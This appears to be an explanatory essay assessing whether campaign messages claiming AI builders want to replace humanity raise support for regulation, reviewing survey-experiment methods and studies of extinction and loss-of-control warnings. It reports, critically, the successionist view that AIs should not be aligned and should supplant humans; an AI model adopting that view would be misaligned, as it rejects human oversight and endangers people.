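# Does telling people that AI's builders want to replace them build support for regulation? The message-testing evidence

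## What "they want to replace you" claims

Campaigners for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) usually warn the public that the technology might take jobs, escape human control or, in the worst case, kill everyone. Some now also claim that the people building AI want it to replace humanity, or would not much mind if it did. This claim draws on successionism, the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity, which some people do hold.

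A successionist message is the claim that people who build AI want or accept machines taking humanity's place. A generic risk message is a warning that AI is dangerous, without that accusation. Campaigners want to know whether the accusation wins more support for regulation than the warning alone. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of the full successionist message. Researchers have tested parts of it, such as warnings about extinction or lost jobs, but how far those results apply to a campaign depends on which parts its wording contains.

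### The message in use

The fullest example is the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human*, a campaign page from a non-profit that has worked on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014. It opens by claiming that Big Tech is racing to build AI systems "designed to replace humans". A heading lower down says Big Tech is "explicitly building AI to replace humankind". The text under it notes that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook have all said they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do more or less every task a human can do. It then argues that the real customer for such a system is the reader's employer, who would use it to do the reader's job faster and more cheaply. The passage ends with "They want to replace you."

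By the institute's own account, the companies have announced that they aim to build a machine that can do human tasks. The claim that they wish to replace humankind is an inference from that aim, so "explicitly" is an overstatement.

*Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that Silicon Valley is making technology "designed not to help us, but to replace us". He had used similar words in October 2025, when he told the news agency AFP, in a report SpaceDaily carried, that AI corporations were racing toward smarter-than-human AI "designed to replace people".

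Other writers make the charge against one person. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in Obsolete in November 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is trying to "replace us with machines" and that a democratic approach to AI is incompatible with that goal.

### Successionism and three remarks

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports on a gathering of people who hold that view. They believe that AIs could become morally superior to humans, so it would be wrong to hold AIs down or even to align them with human values (make them pursue what people want). They think humanity should hand over the world to AIs, even if humans then go extinct.

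Samuel saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI there, and she calls the view highly influential. The author David A. Price is more cautious, calling it a "niche position" with influential believers in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Attendance is weak evidence of belief (Samuel attended too), so Price's wording seems safer.

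Campaigners who want a quotation have a few to choose from, and they differ a good deal in quality.

The best-known statement of this kind is attributed to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and the public knows of it through Musk. On 28 April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he had helped to found. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports his account of a 2015 meeting at which Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives a fuller version, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk's account has some weight because he gave it under oath, but it is one man's memory of a private conversation eleven years earlier.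 He was also seeking more than $150 billion in the case, and his explanation of why OpenAI exists relied on the insult. This evidence is too weak to justify presenting the words as a quotation from Page.

In early October 2026, Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, and Musk was comparing humanity to one. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took the post to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) offers much the same reading and calls it a "rough translation". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving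 as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, that Musk had recast an old warning while still talking about AI's dangers. Musk did not say whether any humans would still be around when the superintelligence reaches the stars, and in April he had told a jury that AI "could kill us all" and that Page's indifference was insane.

Richard Sutton's position is clearer. He won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, and has argued in public that humanity should not resist succession. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* calls him a distinguished advocate of letting artificial life loose, regardless of the consequences for humans. But Sutton is a professor and does not run an AI company. He therefore has less say over what the big companies build than the man who owns one, whose own statement is less plain and can be explained away by his defenders.

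Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of Silicon Valley's ideologies, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists reject the idea of AI as humanity's heir but still want "posthumans" to replace the biological species. These posthumans would be transformed versions of ourselves, either people merged with machines or minds uploaded to computers. If Torres is right, a technologist could truthfully deny being a successionist and still hope for a world without human beings as they are now.

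### What "replace" can mean

To "replace" someone ordinarily means to replace them at work, and the institute mostly uses the word that way in its own explanation. The picture with the "humankind" heading shows an advertisement with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans".

Replacement can also mean losing one's role as a parent or friend, rather than one's wages. Aguirre's statement in the press release moves directly from erased jobs to AI "creeping into our most intimate spaces" and influencing young minds. Alongside Aguirre, Hardin quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide and says families, teachers and doctors should care for children.

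Replacement can also mean that AI takes over decision-making from humans, who survive and may live very well. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026) set off a public quarrel about this on 25 November 2026. Mills's sources described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic disputed the description, and Amodei called it "absurd" the same day. Executives at other companies had already raised the issue, including Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

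Last comes the replacement of the species, which is what successionists have in mind.

People in this debate constantly switch between these senses, sometimes on purpose. In the post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei complained that critics conflate surrendering government to AI with the more ordinary prospect of AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, draws the same distinction and adds that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. Lovely's attack, which appeared the same day, does not really answer Amodei's denial. Lovely accused him of building a machine that makes people obsolete, which could be true even if Amodei is right that machines should not govern.

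Audiences have less context than these writers do for interpreting "They want to replace you." An office worker who has just read about cheaper, faster AI will probably take it as a threat of dismissal. A pensioner has no employer, so to her the sentence means either the end of humankind, as the heading above it announced, or very little. Someone who sees only that sentence in a social media post might think of a chatbot taking a husband's place. If all three then tell a pollster that they favour stricter rules, the campaign has worked, but the result cannot show which loss worried them, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of their support to successionism.

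### The parts of the message

The message has five parts: a loss, somebody to blame for it, an intention, a target and a request. Campaigners can change any of these without changing the others. A passage on another Future of Life Institute page warns of lost jobs and lost control without accusing anyone of wanting to replace people, so it is an example of the generic risk message.

| Part | Future of Life Institute, campaign page | Obsolete | Future of Life Institute, warning passage |
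|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Your job; also "humankind" | People's place in society | Jobs, human control, possibly human life |
| Blamed | "Big Tech", with four companies named | Dario Amodei | Lobbyists and politicians, for delaying rules |
| Intention | "They want to" | "Trying to" | None to replace anyone |
| Target | "You" | "Us" | People in general |
| Request | Stop the development of superhuman AI | Let the public decide whether to build AGI at all | Regulate AI developers |

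A message is successionist if it says that AI's builders intend to replace people, and that intention is the least documented part of the claim. "Want" covers several states of mind. Sutton welcomes succession. Others expect it and accept it, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* counts them as successionists too, because its definition includes ideologies that present replacement as inevitable. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting one such person, an employee of a large AI lab who foresaw humanity living permanently under the rule of an AI. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. A campaigner can fairly say that he accepts the loss of human control, but it would be false to say that he wants it, and in the future he described humans are still alive. Most builders of AI may have neither attitude and may simply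 want to sell a product that does people's work, which is grounds for a complaint about jobs but is not successionism.

The evidence also has only a weak link to the companies accused. The institute's "they" are Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook. Of the three men above, only Page co-founded one of those companies, and his remark comes from someone else's memory.

The policy request varies more than the rest of the wording. The campaign page calls for an end to the development of superhuman AI, whereas in the press release Aguirre asks for "common-sense safety standards". Far more people would probably support standards than a ban, whatever message they saw first, so two tests of identical wording could get different results because they asked about different policies.

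### Three hypotheses about its effect

Campaigners who use the message are betting that it builds support for regulation. Their reasoning is that people can easily dismiss an accident that may never happen, but will see a plan by rich men to get rid of them as a wrong that the law should stop. Some industry leaders seem to fear this effect too. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Anthropic's competitors worry in private that talk of ceding control intensifies the political pushback. Campaigners can also point to a poll of 1,004 likely voters in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute reads as a rejection of an AI race "focused on human replacement". But that doesn't show that the message works, because people who already dislike the idea of replacement may be no more supportive of regulation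 after hearing that somebody wants it.

The claim could also produce backlash, in which listeners move away from the position a message argues for or turn against its sender. The charge may sound like a conspiracy theory to people who have never heard of successionism, and the accused can flatly deny it, as Amodei did. Their allies can also blame the campaigners, as two do in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. David Sacks, an investor and former White House official, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's sour mood about AI, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI blames the rhetoric of "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail thrown at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Listeners who trust those men may think less of the campaigners without thinking less of the companies.

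Or the charge may add no support, because people respond to the danger and ignore the motive. Those who take "replace you" to be about their job in effect hear an ordinary warning about jobs, with someone to blame. Most Americans also already tell pollsters that they support government rules for AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer notes, so any message has less room to increase support.

This last hypothesis could be true even if the message works. A successionist message could raise support well above the level among people who saw no message, but only as much as a generic risk message does. Its added effect, the difference between those two messages, would then be zero. The added effect could also average out to zero if some listeners became angry at the companies and others at the campaigners, moving their support in opposite directions.

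## How message tests work and what they can show

To tell these hypotheses apart, researchers have to compare people who saw the accusation with similar people who saw an ordinary warning, and with others who saw neither. A survey experiment makes these comparisons. Campaigners also use before-and-after surveys, rankings and focus groups, which usually cost less but leave out part of the comparison.

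### Survey experiments

To test the successionist message in a survey experiment, researchers would recruit people, usually online, and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group would read a successionist message, another would read a generic risk message, and a control group would read nothing about AI. Everyone would then answer the same question, such as whether they support stricter rules for AI companies. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers comes from the messages or from chance.

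The treatment effect of a message is:

treatment effect = average answer among people shown the message − average answer among people shown none

The added effect of the successionist message is:

added effect = average answer among people shown the successionist message − average answer among people shown the generic risk message

In an invented example, 60% of the control group support stricter rules, compared with 66% of those who read the generic risk message and 68% of those who read the successionist one. The treatment effects are 6 and 8 points, and the successionist message's added effect is 2 points. A campaigner who tested only the successionist message would report an 8-point gain and might credit the accusation with all of it, although the generic message would have produced 6 of those points.

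Something similar happened with health messages early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people first rated many short messages, and they rated several as more persuasive than a standard one. The researchers then tested four messages in an experiment. All four made people more willing to follow public health guidelines than seeing no message did, but across three studies none of them consistently beat the standard message. An appeal to reciprocity had looked promising, but its advantage did not reappear in a nearly identical study about two weeks later.

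The control group often sees something unrelated instead of nothing. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of campaign advertisements in which the control group watched a public service video, such as one about texting while driving.

Comparing two messages isolates the effect of the accusation only if the messages are otherwise the same. The Future of Life Institute's page warns readers that their jobs are at risk and names four companies, as well as saying what those companies want. If researchers compared it with a general warning about extinction, they could not tell which of these differences had persuaded people. A better test would show the same text with and without the sentence about what the builders want.

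### How many people a test needs

Two groups of people would give slightly different answers even if they had read the same thing, and small groups differ by more than large ones. The number of people a test needs therefore depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For a yes/no question on which about half of people say yes, the usual approximation is:

people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ difference²

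The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The difference is written as a fraction, so 10 points is 0.10.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
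| 3 points | about 4,360 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |

Suppose the invented experiment had 400 people in each group. The margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 7 points either way. The successionist message's 8-point effect is just outside that margin, so the study would show that it builds more support than no message. The generic message's 6-point effect is just inside the margin. But the two effects are only 2 points apart, and with the same margin of error, the successionist message could produce anywhere from about 5 points less support than the generic message to about 9 points more. So the study wouldn't justify reporting that the successionist message works and the generic one doesn't. Detecting a 2-point difference between them would take nearly 10,000 people per group.

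For the same reason, "no significant difference" between two messages in a study of this size rules out only a large difference, so one may still work somewhat better than the other.

Detecting opposite reactions in two groups is even harder. If half the sample are Democrats and half are Republicans, a study needs about four times as many people to show that an effect differs by 10 points between the parties as it needs to show a 10-point effect overall. A small study could easily fail to detect that a message makes one party angry at the companies and the other angry at the campaigners.

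Researchers can save some money by asking about AI rules both before and after the message. If the earlier answers predict the later ones well, adjusting for them removes much of the noise and a smaller sample will do. But people who have just stated a view may stick to it.

### How large the effects usually are

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential race in 59 experiments, with 34,000 people in all. On average, an ad moved viewers' opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects varied little with the ad's sponsor, its tone or the viewer's party.

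Each weekly survey had only 1,000 or 2,000 people, so the estimates were noisy. Coppock and colleagues point out that if only the statistically significant results had been published, readers would have seen a handful of dramatic effects and might have invented theories to explain them. The largest positive estimate was 0.43 scale points, nearly nine times the average. The paper gives it as more than 0.5, which *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects. A single striking result about an AI message deserves suspicion for the same reason until someone replicates it.

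The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed is larger and contains every eligible test, whether or not the results made the campaign that paid for it look good. It covers 146 experiments on 617 ads, with more than 500,000 respondents, all run by the testing company Swayable for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020 and by 0.8 points in that year's presidential race. After the researchers removed the noise from small samples, the standard deviation of the ads' true effects (how far they typically lay from the average) was 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, so ads 50% more effective than average were quite common. Some of the co-authors work for Swayable, which stands to benefit from the paper's conclusion that campaigns should spend more on experiments, but not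 from its finding that the ads had small effects.

They also checked whether an ad's features predicted its success, including its tone, its messenger and its appeals to emotions such as anger. Almost none of these features predicted success consistently across different kinds of election. The one consistent pattern was that "pushier" ads improved opinions of the candidate more than other ads did, though they had no such advantage in winning votes. Angry ads had no reliable advantage, which should worry campaigners who expect the successionist message to work by making people angry. This evidence is indirect, however, because the ads' features were not randomly assigned.

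Hewitt and colleagues included only ads about candidates, not issues. Most people have probably thought less about AI rules than about Donald Trump, so their answers about AI rules may be easier to change. The larger effects in less prominent races fit that guess. Even so, an added effect of 1.5 points would be respectable by this archive's standards, and a test using a yes/no question would need more than 17,000 people per group to detect it reliably.

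If two ads picked at random from the 2018 set typically differ by about 2 points, one successionist text could beat one generic text by that much just because it was better written. Researchers need several versions of each message to separate the effect of the accusation from the effect of the writing. Packer similarly writes in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, on Swayable's website, that a poor score may only mean the campaign hasn't found its best message on that issue yet. Swayable sells repeated testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the archive supports it.

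A survey experiment also measures opinion minutes after people have seen a message they might otherwise have skipped. It cannot show how many people would notice the message in daily life or how long they would remember it. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran ads with more than 1.1 million impressions in a randomised field experiment that measured actual votes by precinct. They found only a small effect, and they note that earlier research found such effects fading quickly. Survey results for an AI message are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what a campaign would achieve.

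### Question wording and high agreement

Measured support also depends on how the question is asked. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 10 and 11 June 2026, which asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%, for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute, a polling and research group, stresses that majorities backed oversight in every version, but the 19-point spread matters more for message testing.

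The eight questions differ in policy and format, so wording alone does not explain the spread. In a cleaner comparison from the poll, 57% of people chose a ban on local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose an identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. Changing the alternative changed support for the ban by 19 points, about eight times the average effect of the 2018 ads.

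The gap is even wider for bans on AI itself. When voters chose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% did. A researcher could therefore find that a majority of voters support a ban, or only about a fifth, by changing the alternative and keeping the message the same.

The wording of the question also affects how many people already agree, and so how much a message can raise support. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled Americans as the 2026 midterm elections approached. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce.

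When 80% of people already agree with a statement, even a perfect message could add only about 20 points, and the remaining fifth are probably the hardest to persuade. A message that wins over one in five of those who don't yet agree would raise support by 10 points if half of people already agreed, and a test would need about 390 people per group to detect that. If 80% already agreed, the same message would raise support by only 4 points, and the test would need about 1,440 people per group. A researcher who ran that second test with 400 people per group might well conclude that the message had failed.

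Other questions leave more room for a message to increase agreement. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. How much room there is among Republicans is uncertain, because YouGov (2026) found a few months earlier that 66% of them thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls used different samples and probably somewhat different wording.

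### Support, salience and action

A message could also succeed without changing anybody's opinion of a policy, by raising the issue's salience or prompting action. Support is whether people favour a rule, salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others, and action is what they do about it, such as voting on it or calling a legislator. If four in five people already want AI under human control, a campaign might gain more by making the issue a higher priority for them than by persuading the remaining fifth.

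Polls often measure salience badly. The Associated Press poll asked how important various goals were but let people call all of them very important, so the answers measure support better than priorities. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but someone can expect that without caring much about AI. A better test would ask people to choose between AI and other issues, such as prices or immigration, after they read one of the messages.

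Action is the hardest of the three to measure, but researchers with small budgets may not need to measure it to compare messages. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results from 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. The version that did better on attitudes or intentions tended to do better on behaviour too, by a similar margin. So if the successionist message beat a generic warning on support, it would probably also beat it on action. However, this finding is about differences between messages, and a message could raise support by several points while prompting hardly anyone to act. The finding also does not cover salience.

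### Before-and-after surveys and MaxDiff

In a before-and-after survey, everyone answers a question, sees the message and answers the question again, and researchers measure the change in their answers. But some people will answer differently because they have thought about the question for longer, or because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to hear. If weeks pass between the two answers, the news may have changed their minds. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the change the message caused. Researchers can fix this by assigning different messages at random and comparing the changes, but that makes the study a survey experiment.

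MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another. The researchers write a list of perhaps a dozen and show each person a few at a time. The person picks the best and the worst of each set, by whatever standard the researchers have chosen, such as which is most convincing. After many sets, every message has competed with many others. A simple score for each is:

MaxDiff score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

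For example, if people saw a message 200 times and picked it as best 90 times and as worst 30 times, its score would be (90 − 30) ÷ 200 = 0.30. Scores run from −1 to 1.

The method's strength is that people who would call both human control and jobs very important have to put one ahead of the other. This is useful for a study like Seismic's, which used the method to rank warnings about AI. But every set produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores average zero when each message appears equally often. Some message will rank first even if none changes anyone's mind, and a mediocre message will score well against bad ones. A high MaxDiff score therefore cannot show that a message raises support for regulation.

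The simple score also hides disagreement. A message that half of people pick as best and half pick as worst scores zero, the same as one that nobody picks as either. When an accusation might win over some listeners and repel others, researchers should look at how many people picked it as best, how many picked it as worst, and who they were.

### Focus groups and dial tests

A focus group brings together about eight or ten people to discuss a message with a moderator. It shows how people understand the words, which matters a good deal for a phrase like "replace you". A moderator could learn within minutes that one participant took it to mean being fired, or that another thought the whole message sounded like a conspiracy theory. But the group is too small to represent the public, so if six of eight participants like a message, we can't infer that 75% of voters would. A confident speaker can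 also sway the other participants.

In a dial test, participants turn a dial to rate a script as they listen, and the researchers plot the average rating second by second. The plot shows where in the script the rating rose or fell, while a survey experiment gives one result for the whole text. Engagious used this method to test scripts about AI. What a rating means depends on the instructions, because a participant may turn the dial down when human extinction is mentioned, since it is unpleasant to hear about, and then support stricter rules because of it. Participants also hear the sentences in a fixed order, so a sentence may rate well only because of the one before it. A dial test can suggest which sentences to cut or keep, but without a control group it cannot show that the script persuades people.

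### Can people tell what will persuade?

MaxDiff, dials and focus groups aren't good substitutes for an experiment, because people mostly can't tell which messages are persuasive. In 2018 O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both people's judgements and the messages' actual effects. The message people judged more persuasive was more effective in 58% of the pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

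People who call a message persuasive tend to end up closer to its position, but many of them were already leaning that way. Someone who fears AI may rate every warning about it nine out of ten, while an enthusiast may rate every warning three. Their ratings predict which of them will support regulation, but don't show which warning works better.

Professionals seem to do little better. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in large survey experiments (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results, and both groups did barely better than chance. In AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, Kalla concludes that practitioners who write such messages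 have "fairly poor intuitions" about what will persuade people. The campaigners' confidence in the successionist message and some industry leaders' fear of such talk are both intuitions of this kind.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* offers some contrary evidence. It reports that academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, and that the forecasts were correlated with the results. But every group overestimated the effects. The more pessimistic result deserves more weight because it comes from 172 messages on 21 issues, rather than seven messages on one.

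## Extinction and loss-of-control messages against no message

The successionist message has to work better than an ordinary warning that AI could wipe out humanity or escape its control. People who have just read such a warning usually rate AI as somewhat more dangerous than people who have read nothing. They probably also support regulation a little more, but there is less evidence for that because most researchers asked only about the danger.

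### Catastrophic headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest experiments on this question, with 10,800 people recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about harms AI is already doing, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

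The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the range. The ten-point result was no longer significant after the researchers, who had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, corrected for the number they had tested.

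A rise of 0.25 points is about 6% of the distance from the bottom of a five-point scale to the top. It is about five times the average effect that Coppock and colleagues found when they showed people presidential ads and asked about the candidate. The comparison is loose, because opinions about AI are probably easier to change than opinions about presidential candidates, and Hoes and Gilardi asked about what the headlines had just described.

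People rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so it is also a little unclear whether they were rating what AI will do or what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The consistent effect they report is still the one on capability, and someone can come to believe that AI could end humanity without thinking that it will.

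### Why present harms still worried people more

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about extinction, even when they had just read the existential headlines. People rated AI as more capable of causing the present harms and more likely to cause them, though they thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened.

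The two findings are easy to confuse. A woman might rate extinction at 3 out of 10 and misinformation at 7, then rate extinction at 4 after reading the existential headlines. The headlines have made her more worried about extinction, but she still worries more about misinformation. The first finding is about her move from 3 to 4, and the second is about the gap between 4 and 7. Neither shows whether a headline about misinformation would have moved her more.

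The gap is better evidence about how salient extinction is to people than about whether extinction warnings work. Campaigners cannot conclude from it that the warnings fail, although people in the field often talk as if they could. In research for the Seismic Foundation, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that extinction also comes out low when people have to rank warnings about AI against one another. A campaign that talks only about extinction may struggle to hold people's attention.

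Hoes and Gilardi were mainly interested in whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and it mostly doesn't seem to. In the first study, the existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed significance after correction. That drop did not reappear in the third. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, treats this as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but points out that governments and funders still might be. A campaign that warns about extinction probably won't make people less concerned about their jobs.

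### Risks compared with benefits

Some experiments compare an article about AI's risks with one about its benefits, and their results need careful interpretation. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 862 people in Germany read a news-style article about AI as a source of scientific information. Those whose article emphasised progress trusted AI more than those whose article emphasised risk.

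That gap does not show how much of the difference the risk article caused, because the progress article may have raised trust, the risk article may have lowered it, or both. A campaigner who attributed the whole gap to the warning would probably overestimate what warnings do, since most of the public isn't reading glowing articles about AI just before the campaign reaches them. Trust in AI is also different from opposition to regulation, since a person can trust a chatbot's answer about vaccines and still want the government to inspect the company that made it.

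### From perceived risk to support for regulation

Hoes and Gilardi asked people about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second study, about AI policy. But their article is about distraction, and the results it discusses are about perceived risk. Their data are online, so someone could work out how the headlines affected support for regulation without running a new survey.

The best evidence on that comes from Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to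 hope. Her policy questions followed the wording of a 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the fearful article's readers chose the highest answer, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest answer.

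Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Readers of all three articles were significantly more supportive than the control group of having a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the three groups did not differ significantly from one another. An automatic summary under Roniger's post nevertheless states that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation", and campaigners could easily mistake that for a finding. With roughly 300 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

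Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among people who read the fearful article. Support rose with the amount of fear people reported and fell with the amount of hope. Both the fearful and the hopeful article also made people slightly more likely to say they would read up on the risks or talk about them.

The article that frightened people most therefore had no clear advantage in winning support for a regulator. Roniger's analysis suggests why. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, but so did people who thought regulation would work and people who found their article credible. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, and the hopeful one left them more confident that rules could help. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the comparison between the groups, because she assigned the articles but had no control over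 how people reacted to them. People who trust government may have found the hopeful article more believable.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an observational study of European attitudes, is consistent with this. Whether people thought existing EU regulation was appropriate was among the strongest predictors of whether they wanted legal requirements for AI. If that relationship is causal, a warning can convince people that AI is dangerous without changing their views on regulation, because they think the authorities are already dealing with the danger. Roniger mentions that Republicans similarly saw more risk from AI than other people did but supported regulating it less.

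A successionist message that alarmed people but did nothing else might therefore not win much support for a regulator. "They want to replace you" also doesn't give people a reason to think a regulator could stop them. If people find it less credible than a plain warning, it could alarm them without adding any support. It might work better if it asked for a pause instead.

These results come from one article per tone, and the articles must have differed in ways other than tone, though Roniger says she wrote them all herself to keep them comparable. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing statistical methods, so the finding that all three articles beat the control group deserves more confidence than the explanations for it.

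Wilson reports much larger numbers in *Effective AI Outreach*. He gave each of 100 Americans, including 20 friends and family members, one of four short texts about AI risk, apparently in early 2025. 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. He concludes that public opinion is highly tractable.

There was no control group, and he did not measure anyone's opinion beforehand. He asked people whether the text had changed their minds, and offered one answer for a decrease, one for no change and three for an increase. A list like that makes it easy for most people to report an increase, particularly if they know the man who wrote it. The figures are almost useless for estimating the size of the effect.

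Of the texts compared in the pilot, a story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored highest on both concern and support for regulation. On a scale from −1 to 3, its readers reported an average increase of 2.04 in support for regulation, compared with 1.56 to 1.60 for three other texts: one on expert opinion, one on AI pursuing goals too literally and one comparing humans to an eight-year-old in charge of a company. But each text had only 25 readers, and the differences were not statistically significant. People also spent over four minutes on the story and under two on the expert opinions, so the story's length may have helped.

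### Surveys with no control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, has run two rounds of before-and-after surveys. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing one news article or video. The materials included a Vox explainer and a CNN video of Stephen Hawking. *AI x-risk in the news* describes the second round, which used seven newer items.

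*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a similar study at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then put questions and counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares asked attendees about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

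| Survey | People | What they saw | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | 500 in the US and the Netherlands | One article or video | From 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 in the US | One article or video | Up by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 at a public event | About an hour of talk and discussion | From 50.5% to 56.9% |

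Every average rose, and at least some of that increase is probably real, but without control groups, nobody can say how much of it the materials caused. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a before-and-after study of 1,794 people in three countries, likewise found that concern rose after every story about AI risks. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a better design, giving different people different packets of articles, including one on severe risks to society labelled "Doomsday".

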